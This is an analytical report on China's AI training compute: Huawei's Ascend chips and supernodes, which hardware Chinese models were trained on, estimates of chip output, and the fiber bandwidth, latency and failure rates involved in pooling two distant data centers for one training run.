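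The main supernode in use, CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. SemiAnalysis puts its peak 16-bit performance at 300 PFLOPS, about the same as 300 H100s. Each chip can exchange data with the others at 400 gigabytes per second, as much as the whole link in China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial could carry.

Connections this fast make tensor and expert parallelism practical among far more chips than fit in one server. The supernode has about 49 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes about 26 terabytes before activations, which would fit in one supernode.

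Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system with 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. Some of its connections are faster than others. Groups of 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Traffic between distant chips can hit congestion, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

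Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* reports that Huawei plans a still larger system of up to 524 EFLOPS, also due in late 2026. If this is an 8-bit figure, it corresponds to 64 SuperPoDs with about 524,000 chips, or 265,000 H100-equivalents. Building one at that size would take half of the year's 950-series chips, by Epoch AI's production estimate, so a customer is unlikely to receive one soon.

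### LongCat-2.0

Chinese companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models in their data from 2017 to 2024. The first Chinese language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

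The delivery company Meituan provides the best evidence that Chinese chips can now handle a much larger run. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports the company's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token, and was trained on over 35 trillion tokens.

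At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest documented Chinese run on one cluster therefore used roughly seven times as much computation as the largest documented run that pooled several, the Shanghai laboratory's run on nine clusters.

*LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's description of the model, refers to the hardware as "AI ASIC superpods" without giving the maker, the number of chips or the location. An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work. The superpods are presumably on one site, because they are linked by specialized connections.

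Meituan said that its accelerators have less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham take this to rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and conclude that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar, with 64 gigabytes.

The 910C is still a strong candidate. It consists of two halves, and *SLAI T-Rex*, a 2026 report on training with these chips, gives the memory of a 910C processor as 64 gigabytes, apparently because the software treats each half separately. Meituan may have counted the same way. Its supernodes also contain up to 48 machines, which at eight chips per machine makes 384 chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix 384.

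Whether the 50,000 accelerators with 64 gigabytes each are 910Bs or halves of 910Cs hardly affects the estimate of computing power, because both have the same peak rate. Their combined peak equals that of about 19,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Horinger's.

Meituan has not disclosed utilization either, but it says that pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) took "millions of accelerator-days". If this means at least two million, the run lasted at least 40 days on 50,000 accelerators, and average utilization, including any downtime, was at most about 16%. True utilization could be somewhat higher because the 6-FLOP rule leaves out part of the work of processing long texts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar result, with a central estimate of 33 days for the run length. They assume that the accelerators reached 30% utilization while working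 and made progress between 40% and 75% of the time.

Meituan reports no lasting jumps in the training loss and no rollbacks, in which engineers return to an earlier copy of the model because training has gone wrong. This suggests the chips computed accurately, but it doesn't show how often they failed, since engineers can restart from the latest copy after an ordinary fault. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's 30-day training run for an earlier model with 560 billion parameters was available 98.48% of the time and recovered from faults without manual help. If LongCat-2.0's run was available as often, most of its low utilization came from slow computation or communication rather than downtime.

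In independent tests, the finished model performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. That puts it below the leading models. The result is weak evidence about the chips, because data and model design also affect it.

### DeepSeek V4 on Ascend chips

It is less clear how much DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. DeepSeek said it had optimized the model for Ascend, and Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support V4, but both statements could refer to inference alone. Reuters later reported, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham recount, that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage.

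The training stage matters because pre-training usually requires by far the most computation in a single run. Later stages, called post-training, adapt the model to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problems. Much of post-training is generating and scoring many answers, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication.

According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this would be enough for much of DeepSeek's inference and post-training. They find no proof that V4 was pre-trained on Ascend chips, and they think DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

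Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained V4-Pro, the largest version of V4, on Huawei 910C chips in CloudMatrix 384 supernodes. The institute adapted the model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to operations research, such as planning deliveries or factory schedules. Its engineers raised the chips' utilization from 11.67% with openly available settings to 34.22%.

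In one measured training step, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Tensor and data parallelism together caused 48% of that communication time. Pipeline parallelism caused 37%, partly because some stages had to wait for others. Expert parallelism caused only 15%, which the institute attributes to the supernode's fast connections.

Memory was another obstacle, so the initial layout used tensor parallelism across four processors to make the model fit. The engineers reduced this to two for the attention layers, which compare the tokens in a text with each other. They also moved the optimizer's records to the servers' main memory and fetched each part while the chips were updating the previous one.

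The software also divided each step into over 200,000 small operations, 58% of which took less than 20 microseconds. Each operation had to be started separately and often had to fetch data from memory again. The engineers combined many of these operations and used an AI agent to rewrite some of the slowest ones.

These changes made training 2.93 times as fast on the same chips. The institute would have needed a relative efficiency of 98% to get the same gain by joining three equal sites with the original software. A Chinese company with low utilization may do better to invest in software for one site than in a long-distance link, although it could eventually do both.

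### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend chips vary by a factor of two or more. For 2024, SemiAnalysis gives 507,000, mostly 910Bs, while Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 910Bs. For 2025, SemiAnalysis gives 805,000, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000, while Blablová and Rahman mention a target of 400,000. The lower figures may leave out chips made with foreign parts. Much of Huawei's production has used silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and obtained through other companies.

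Epoch AI expects about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main near-term limit. It consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches the arithmetic units quickly. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Before American export controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026.

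The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei can make in 2026 with each source of memory.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the chips are therefore 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the part of inference that depends least on memory speed. The other half have HBM and are equivalent to about 490,000 H100s. The total may be too high, because Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* gives 750,000 as Huawei's plan for the whole 950 series, not for the 950PR alone.

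The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have the computing power of about 121,000 H100s, or one and a half times that of the Horinger site. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Matching today's Colossus 2 would take more than all of that year's output.

Huawei could still build a larger site than Horinger by sending more of its chips to one place, which would avoid the need for a long-distance link. The chips Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026 have about 11 times Horinger's computing power, but many companies want a share. Blablová and Rahman describe the Chinese AI industry as fragmented among dozens of developers, and inference takes up a large part of the supply.

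Other Chinese manufacturers also supply chips, but these are hard to combine with Huawei's Ascend chips in the same training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025. They also report that Iluvatar had delivered about 52,000 chips by the middle of that year and that more than 10,000 Biren chips have been deployed. They suggest using these chips for experiments, fine-tuning and inference, which would free large groups of identical Ascend chips for the main training run.

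### Training on Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company that needs a large single site can also rent one in another country. American export rules restrict chip shipments to China, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that they do not cap customers' remote access, even to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Cloud companies in the United States and elsewhere sell this access. Nobody has published how much Chinese customers rent or how much of it they use for training.

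ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from domestic chip makers and from foreign chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. Horinger accounts for only about 3% of the total.

Many Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips for training, wherever the chips are. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, largely because Huawei's software was less reliable. Renting chips abroad lets a company keep its existing software and train on faster chips in one place, but leaves the company dependent on American rules that could change.

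## The link that a frontier-scale run would need

Chinese organizations have reported training across sites up to 2,000 kilometers apart, but never with close to the computing power of the largest single sites. The table lists the main trials in order of distance.

| Reported by | Distance | Chips | Parameters | What crossed the link | Relative efficiency | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
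| Zhang | 120 km | 64 Ascend 910B | 13 and 72 billion | Pipeline traffic | No single-site run | Single-site speed |
| Developing Telecoms | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion | Pipeline traffic, gradients or both | Over 95% | Make of chip, link capacity, batch size, duration |
| Developing Telecoms | 500 km | 1,024 | 177 billion | Pipeline traffic, gradients or both | 97% to 99% | Make of chip, batch size, duration |
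| ZTE | 600 km | 1,024 | 70 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Make of chip, batch size, duration |
| PANews | 1,500 km | Several makes | "Hundreds of billions" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Number and makes of chip, link capacity, duration |
| 周 and colleagues | 2,000 km | 24 Nvidia H20 | 101 billion | Pipeline traffic | 88.75% to 97.95% without competing traffic | Link capacity, whether the fiber was an installed cable |
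| 周 and colleagues | 2,000 km | 24 Nvidia H20 and 4 Iluvatar cards | 101 billion | Pipeline traffic | No comparable single-site run | Link capacity, whether the fiber was an installed cable |
| Li and colleagues | Undisclosed | Up to 10,112 of several makes | 100 billion | All parameters, about every two hours | About 94% | Makes of chip, cities, distances |

The organizations involved reported their own results in every case, and no outside group is known to have repeated a trial. 周 and colleagues complain that the industry discloses very little despite its many announcements. They add that nearly all of the other trials relied on manual setup, and that none combined data centers with different owners.

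The trials differ most in scale and published detail, and the synchronous tests with the most detail used the fewest chips. The 64-chip test is the only one that ran entirely on Chinese chips of a named make. Zhang reports that a better pipeline schedule shortened the average step by about 9.1%. Together with the 78.91% reduction in idle time, this implies the chips were idle about 11% of the time with the ordinary schedule and 2% with the new one.

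No trial that synchronized at every step is known to have used more than 1,024 chips. Two sites the size of Huawei's data center in Horinger would have the computing power of 162,000 H100s. That is at least 158 times as much as any of those trials is known to have used, assuming their chips were no faster than H100s, and about 49 times as much as the Shanghai laboratory's nine clusters have.

### Two sites the size of Horinger

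The link estimates below for a run of that size assume that two sites, each with 81,000 H100-equivalents, train one model together at 35% utilization, with 30 million tokens per step. That utilization is close to the 34% that the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached on Huawei chips. The estimates are rough arithmetic, not measurements or published figures. They use the H100's 16-bit peak rate because the Ascend chips now at Horinger would normally train with 16-bit numbers.

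162,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. With 1 trillion parameters, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

computation per step = 6 × 10¹² × 30 million = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

time per step = 1.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ (5.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.2 seconds

gradients per step = 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits

link = 16 terabits ÷ 3.2 seconds = 5 terabits per second each way

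A sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose that it has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them at a time, much like Meituan's LongCat-2.0. It can send either gradients or, if the sites split its layers between them, pipeline traffic. For the pipeline, assume a hidden size of 8,192 and one crossing between the sites:

activations per step = 30 million × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.49 terabytes, or 3.9 terabits

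The table applies the same steps to all three cases.

| | Dense, gradients | Sparse, gradients | Sparse, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| FLOP per step | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Computing time per step | 3.2 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| Data per step, each way | 2 TB | 3.2 TB | 0.49 TB |
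| Link, each way | 5 Tbit/s | 160 Tbit/s | 25 Tbit/s |

These are minimum rates, at which the transfer takes exactly as long as the computation and fully overlaps with it. If a gradient exchange at these rates did not overlap at all, the dense model's step would take 6.4 seconds. One site alone would process the same batch in that time, so the second site would not speed up training.

If the exchange doesn't overlap with the computation, it can take at most a ninth as long as the computation for the run to reach 90% relative efficiency. The dense model would then need a link of 45 terabits per second, and the sparse model one of over 1,400. Real software falls somewhere between full overlap and none.

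The 2,000-kilometer test is a check on the pipeline estimate. Its 24 H20s had a combined peak speed equal to about 3.6 H100s and sent roughly half a gigabit per second in each direction. Scaling that traffic up in proportion to the computing power of a frontier-scale run gives a little over 20 terabits per second, close to the 25 in the table.

### Why sparse models need a faster link

A sparse model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, but it has to synchronize all of them. Different tokens use different experts, so almost every expert has new gradients by the end of a large batch.

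The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) describes a current example, Intern-S1-Pro. It has 1 trillion parameters and 512 experts, and uses eight experts and about 22 billion parameters for each token. If a batch of 30 million tokens were spread evenly over the 512 experts, each expert in a layer would process about 470,000 tokens per step. The sites could not save bandwidth by skipping unused experts, because there would be hardly any.

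Combining the steps above gives a general formula for the gradient exchange:

link in bits per second ≈ 8 × bytes per gradient × total parameters × FLOP per second ÷ (6 × parameters used per token × tokens per step)

In a dense model, the two parameter counts are equal and cancel out. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs the same 5 terabits per second as one with a trillion, because it has a tenth as many gradients to send and a tenth as much time to send them.

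In a sparse model, the required bandwidth rises with the ratio of total parameters to those used per token. That ratio is 32 in the example, which raises the requirement from 5 terabits per second to 160. For Intern-S1-Pro the ratio is about 45, so the link would need to carry roughly 230 terabits per second.

A pipeline avoids this problem because its traffic depends on the hidden size, not on the number of experts. A larger model can also need less bandwidth. If a sparse model used 500 billion parameters per token and had a hidden size of 16,384, its activations would be twice as large but each token would take ten times as long to compute, so the pipeline would need only about 5 terabits per second.

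### Larger batches and smaller numbers

Steps of 0.16 seconds are probably too short to be practical. If each text has 8,192 tokens, a batch of 30 million tokens contains about 3,700 texts, or one for every 44 H100-equivalents. With so little work per chip, it would be hard to reach 35% utilization. At the assumed speed, the two sites would also process 35 trillion tokens, about as many as LongCat-2.0 used, in just over two days. A company with this much hardware would probably train a larger model or use a larger batch.

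Large American runs have much longer steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that normal steps at Meta average about 20 seconds. If the sparse model's steps took that long, its gradient exchange would need only 1.3 terabits per second. But a step can be long because the batch is large, the model is large or utilization is poor, and in the last case the run needs less bandwidth only because it wastes computing power.

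The table shows how batch size and precision change the minimum link in each direction, in terabits per second.

| Tokens per step | Dense, 4 bytes | Dense, 2 bytes | Dense, 1 byte | Sparse, 4 bytes | Sparse, 2 bytes | Sparse, 1 byte | Sparse pipeline, 2 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 20 | 10 | 5 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 25 |
| 30 million | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 25 |
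| 60 million | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 25 |
| 120 million | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 25 |

Doubling the batch halves the bandwidth needed for gradients but doesn't change what the pipeline needs. At 2 bytes per value, the sparse model's gradients need less bandwidth than its pipeline only above about 195 million tokens per step.

At 120 million tokens per step, a run on 35 trillion tokens would update the model about 290,000 times. Liu Yunjie of Purple Mountain Laboratories said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters usually takes over 500,000 updates, though 290,000 may be enough.

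Some training software adds gradients at 4 bytes each to limit rounding errors, which doubles the traffic compared with 2-byte gradients. One-byte gradients would halve the 2-byte traffic, but small gradients may be rounded to zero. Google's tests with 4-bit values are only indirect evidence that one-byte gradients would work, because the sites in those tests exchanged the model changes from many training steps instead of the gradients from a single step.

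### How many fibers

The dense model's gradients would easily fit in one pair of fibers. Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案* describes a national backbone that connects the eight computing hubs over more than 190,000 kilometers of links. Each line carries 80 wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 32 terabits per second, up from 8 terabits in the previous generation. The gradients would take up 13 of the 80 wavelengths.

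The sparse pipeline would need about 62 wavelengths, more than three quarters of the pair. The sparse model's gradients would need 400, enough to fill five pairs.

Newer equipment can double the capacity of a fiber, but not necessarily over long distances. Developing Telecoms reported the trial that reached 64 terabits per second using 80 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each, enough to carry the sparse model's gradients on three fiber pairs. The 400-gigabit system uses QPSK, a signal with 2 bits per symbol in each polarization. The 800-gigabit equipment that Chang and colleagues tested over about 71 kilometers of cable packs up to 4 bits into each symbol, which makes the signal harder to read over long distances. For a 2,000-kilometer route, 32 terabits per second is the safer assumption.

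Inside a data center, 160 terabits per second would be unremarkable. Zhai and colleagues describe Alibaba Cloud's pods, which are groups of up to 15,000 GPUs, each with 400 gigabits per second of network capacity. A full pod's links to the rest of the network have a fifteenth of its GPUs' combined capacity, or 400 terabits per second.

China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial also had a large link for its number of GPUs, with about 3 gigabits per second for each. The sparse gradient exchange needs only 1 gigabit per second per H100-equivalent. Keeping the trial's ratio with 162,000 GPUs would take about 500 terabits per second, or 16 fiber pairs at 32 terabits per second each.

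### What a reserved link might cost

Chinese operators don't appear to publish prices for a leased fiber pair or a reserved 400- or 800-gigabit wavelength between computing hubs, so the cost of such a link is unknown. Zhang calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks for cross-site training impractical because they are expensive and use their bandwidth inefficiently. In the example without overlap, a link fast enough for 90% relative efficiency would be idle 90% of the time, and other customers could not safely use it in the gaps.

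周 and colleagues expect that mainly training runs for large general-purpose models would use dedicated links, either direct fiber connections or fixed circuits on an operator's optical network.

It is unclear whether Chinese hubs have dark fiber comparable to what *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes in the United States. A company that owns both the data centers and the cables, such as China Telecom, would not pay a market price, but it would give up income from other customers.

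The price of a better link is unknown, but we can estimate what it would be worth. In 2024 Zhai and colleagues put the cost of a 3,000-GPU job at $20,000 per hour, or about $6.70 per GPU-hour. At that price, running 162,000 GPUs for 90 days would cost $2.3 billion, so each percentage point of relative efficiency would be worth about $23 million. Chinese accelerators may be much cheaper to rent, but even at a quarter of the price, a point would be worth almost $6 million.

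Spending tens of millions of dollars on the link could therefore make sense for a run of this size. A customer who rents 24 chips for three days would pay less than $12,000 for them at the same price, so a dedicated link would not be worth the cost.

Electricity for the network would be a minor expense. Huawei claims its optical switching platform uses 0.1 watts per gigabit per second. At 160 terabits per second, that is 16 kilowatts, compared with 170 megawatts for the computing equipment at Horinger. Amplifiers and other equipment along the route would use more, but still very little next to the computing equipment.

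### Synchronizing less often

With DiLoCo, average traffic falls in proportion to the number of steps between exchanges. The figures in the table apply if the sites send the model in pieces and keep training during the transfer.

| | Every step | Every 30 steps | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps, 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5 Tbit/s | 170 Gbit/s | 50 Gbit/s | 12 Gbit/s |
| Sparse | 160 Tbit/s | 5.3 Tbit/s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 0.4 Tbit/s |

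Even the sparse model would then need only a small part of one fiber pair. With an exchange every 100 steps, two 800-gigabit wavelengths would be barely enough. Together they would have half the capacity of China Telecom's link in the 500-kilometer trial.

The simpler version, in which both sites stop until the exchange is finished, needs much more bandwidth. The sparse model computes for 16 seconds between exchanges, so each exchange can take only 0.84 seconds if relative efficiency is to stay at 95%. That requires about 30 terabits per second. The pipeline needs slightly less, and it does not change how the model learns.

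The Shanghai laboratory's two-hour interval would reduce the average to less than 4 gigabits per second, but it would be too long for much faster sites. A faster site has to exchange data more often to keep the number of steps between exchanges the same. The two sites in the example would process 1.3 trillion tokens in two hours, compared with about 6 billion for all of the clusters together in the run that Li and colleagues describe. Their copies of the model would take tens of thousands of separate steps between exchanges, far more than anyone has tested.

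Infrequent synchronization is therefore the cheapest way to connect two such sites, but also the least certain to work. The most careful tests of model quality went up to only 10 billion parameters, with an exchange every 30 steps. The sparse model in this example has 160 times as many parameters.

### Delay and its variation

A simulation by the fiber manufacturer Corning suggests that distance could be a worse problem than bandwidth. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated data parallelism between two sites with up to 8,192 GPUs in total. Training GPT-3 at 1,000 kilometers took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers on H100s, and about 4 times as long on the slower A100s. In a smaller simulation with 256 GPUs, doubling the bandwidth raised the share of time spent computing by at most 0.66%.

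This seems to contradict Nvidia's real test over roughly the same distance, which lost less than 4%. The main difference is probably how often the chips had to wait. In the simulation, the sites synchronized each layer's gradients separately. Papavasileiou and colleagues say that gradient messages are typically 1 to 100 megabytes. Sending 100 megabytes over a link of 100 gigabytes per second takes 1 millisecond, while light needs 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber. If each message has to wait for the previous one, extra bandwidth hardly helps.

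A real run can have many messages in transit at once, so the delays overlap. The simulation also assumed that GPUs compute at their theoretical peak, which leaves less time to hide communication than in a real run. Its result is a reason to adapt ordinary training software to the distance, but it doesn't show that all data parallelism is impractical over 1,000 kilometers.

The proposed remedy is hollow-core fiber, in which Corning has a commercial interest. It reduced the slowdown on H100s from 26 times to about 17. Papavasileiou and colleagues found the best balance at 10 to 100 kilometers, where hollow-core fiber increased the share of time spent computing by up to 25 percentage points. At 1,000 kilometers, the chips were idle most of the time with either type of fiber.

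Even with well-designed software, delay matters more when steps are very short. Waiting for one 20-millisecond round trip over 2,000 kilometers adds 12% to the sparse model's 0.16-second step, but only 0.6% to the dense model's 3.2-second step.

Variation in the delay causes further waits, because a gradient exchange finishes only when its last piece arrives. If the exchange uses 5,000 connections, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being late in a given step, at least one will be late in more than 99% of steps. A network can therefore look very reliable on average and still slow down the whole run.

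Competing traffic is a common cause, even inside a single data center. Zhai and colleagues ran a model similar to GPT-3 on 64 GPUs and then started a second, smaller job that shared its switches. The first model's average step time rose 11%, from 1.53 to 1.70 seconds.

With a pipeline, the software can prepare for delay by sending extra microbatches ahead. Zhang estimates how much one-way delay this hides:

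hidden delay = extra forward passes × (forward time + backward time) ÷ 2

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20, one extra forward pass hides 15 milliseconds of network delay. That covers the 10 milliseconds light takes to travel through 2,000 kilometers of fiber and leaves 5 for sending the data and for variation in the delay. If congestion raises the delay to 20 milliseconds, the pipeline stalls unless another microbatch is already on its way. The calculation therefore depends on a predictable network delay.

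### When the fiber breaks

If the link between two sites breaks, a run that uses data parallelism could continue at one of them, because each site has at least one full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. A pipeline run would have to stop at both sites, since each holds only part of the model. This is a good reason to choose data parallelism for a dense model even if a pipeline would need less bandwidth.

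Automatic rerouting can prevent a long stop, but it needs a second route with enough free capacity. The sparse gradient exchange would need five more fiber pairs, in a separate cable far enough away that one excavator could not cut both. A backup route that is 500 kilometers longer also adds 5 milliseconds to every round trip.

Even the 50-millisecond switch that China Telecom achieved would interrupt 1 terabyte of data at 160 terabits per second, and the sites would have to send most of it again. At 5 terabits per second, the switch would interrupt about 31 gigabytes.

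None of the trial reports includes how often the long-distance link failed in normal use. Developing Telecoms describes deliberate tests in the 120-kilometer trial, which show what a failure does but not how many failures to expect in three months.

### When chips fail

At this scale, faults in the chips and servers would probably interrupt training far more often than faults in the fiber between the sites. Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 unexpected interruptions of a Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of them, devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%, and network switches and cables caused only 5.3%. But a cut in a long-distance cable may take hours to repair, while software can usually replace a faulty server automatically.

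Meta estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. In a fully synchronous run, each failure forces all the GPUs to stop and restart from a saved copy of the model. This takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave as little as 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

Restarting also takes longer as a run grows. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, because the software has to load data and prepare its programs again.

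If failures increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, 162,000 GPUs would have one about every 11 minutes. A 10-minute restart would then leave only 10% of the time for training. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which works out to one every 31 minutes for 162,000 GPUs in servers of eight. With the same restart time, that would leave 68% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why the two rates differ so much.

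Two sites like Horinger would have more chips than this, between 214,000 and 426,000 based on Epoch AI's estimates, because each Ascend chip is slower than an H100. At Meta's failure rates per chip, a failure would occur every 4 to 23 minutes. If failures came every 4 minutes, a run that restarted everything after each one would make very little progress.

There is little evidence on whether Chinese chips fail more or less often. The Shanghai run, which used up to 10,112 accelerators, had 41 cluster failures in 33 days, or about 1.2 per day. At Meta's lower rate, that many accelerators would have 2.9 failures per day. The comparison is weak because clusters joined and left the Shanghai run, the two organizations may count failures differently, and three quarters of the Shanghai failures came from one new cluster.

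Meta limits the effect of failures by dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model. After a failure, only the affected group restarts, while the others continue with a smaller batch. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the average stall from 10 minutes to 3, and Salpekar and colleagues put the share of useful training time at 80%. With a failure every 11 minutes, a 3-minute stall would leave about 73% of the time for training.

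To catch up without making the others wait, a restarted group copies the model's current state from working GPUs while they process the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes zeros in place of gradients but receives the other groups' gradients. It then makes the same update as they do, so all copies of the model are identical again.

This method would suit two distant sites, because only the gradient exchange runs between groups. Meta already keeps each group inside one building or network zone and exchanges gradients between nearby buildings, where the delay is 30 times that between GPUs in the same rack. A whole site rejoining the run would have to copy the model's weights and optimizer state, typically 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, or six to seven times as much data as one set of 2-byte gradients. On a link with only the minimum bandwidth, this would take as long as six or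 seven training steps, so the working site would have to pause briefly.

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a single expert jumped by more than 10 million. With data parallelism, the next exchange would spread such an error to the other site.

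Meta looks for these faults by running the same training steps several times and comparing the results. This works on identical chips, but healthy chips of different makes round numbers differently. Two sites with different makes of chip would therefore have to run the checks separately, and engineers at both might spend days looking for a fault that exists at only one.

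## How much larger a pooled run could be

Pooling is worthwhile only if the combined run is larger than what the biggest of the sites could do alone in the same time:

gain = (computing power of all pooled sites ÷ computing power of the largest site) × relative efficiency

A gain of 1 means the extra sites add nothing. Two equal sites reach that point when relative efficiency falls to 50%. Adding a smaller site leaves less room for losses, so a site a tenth the size of the largest is worth adding only if relative efficiency stays above 91%.

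The formula assumes that utilization is the same at every site. It measures how many tokens a run processes, not how much the model learns from them.

### What one site could do

If all 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site ran for 100 days at 35% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform

81,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 24 times the computation used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and it is a generous baseline. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall short of their H100-equivalent rating in practice because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% on paper. A shortfall of that size would have the same effect as lowering utilization from 35% to about 28%.

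A single run is also unlikely to get the whole site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a summary of Epoch AI's November 2026 report, puts the site's stock at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. A run on all of them would use at least twice as many accelerators as Meituan claims for LongCat-2.0. ChinaTalk estimates from demand that all model training in China needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger alone would provide almost two thirds of that. Even the largest American site, Colossus 2, has several users, which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic.

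If a run could use only Building 5, the baseline would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Connecting the campus's other buildings with a few kilometers of fiber would then double the size of the run.

### Two equal sites

With a second site the size of Horinger and a relative efficiency of 95%, the gain is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, and the run grows to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 95% is slightly below what Nvidia measured between Chicago and Virginia, but Nvidia used only 3,072 GPUs.

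No public source documents a second operating Chinese site of this size. DeepSeek's planned order for Ulanqab would match that size, but TechNode reports that those chips are for inference. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's site in Hebei, roughly 260 kilometers from Horinger, has 32,000 H100-equivalents, all from Nvidia H20s. Adding that site to Horinger would give a gain of 1.3 at 95%.

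A more equal pair could exist in 2028. Xataka reports that Huawei's sister campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, could reach about 151,000 H100-equivalents in December 2027. Horinger should have 141,000 two months later. The larger site is now Wuhu, so the gain at 95% would be

(151,000 + 141,000) ÷ 151,000 × 0.95 ≈ 1.8

Huawei would own both sites, which are about 1,200 kilometers apart in a straight line. That makes this pair the most plausible candidate for a large pooled run on Chinese chips.

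### One large site and five smaller ones

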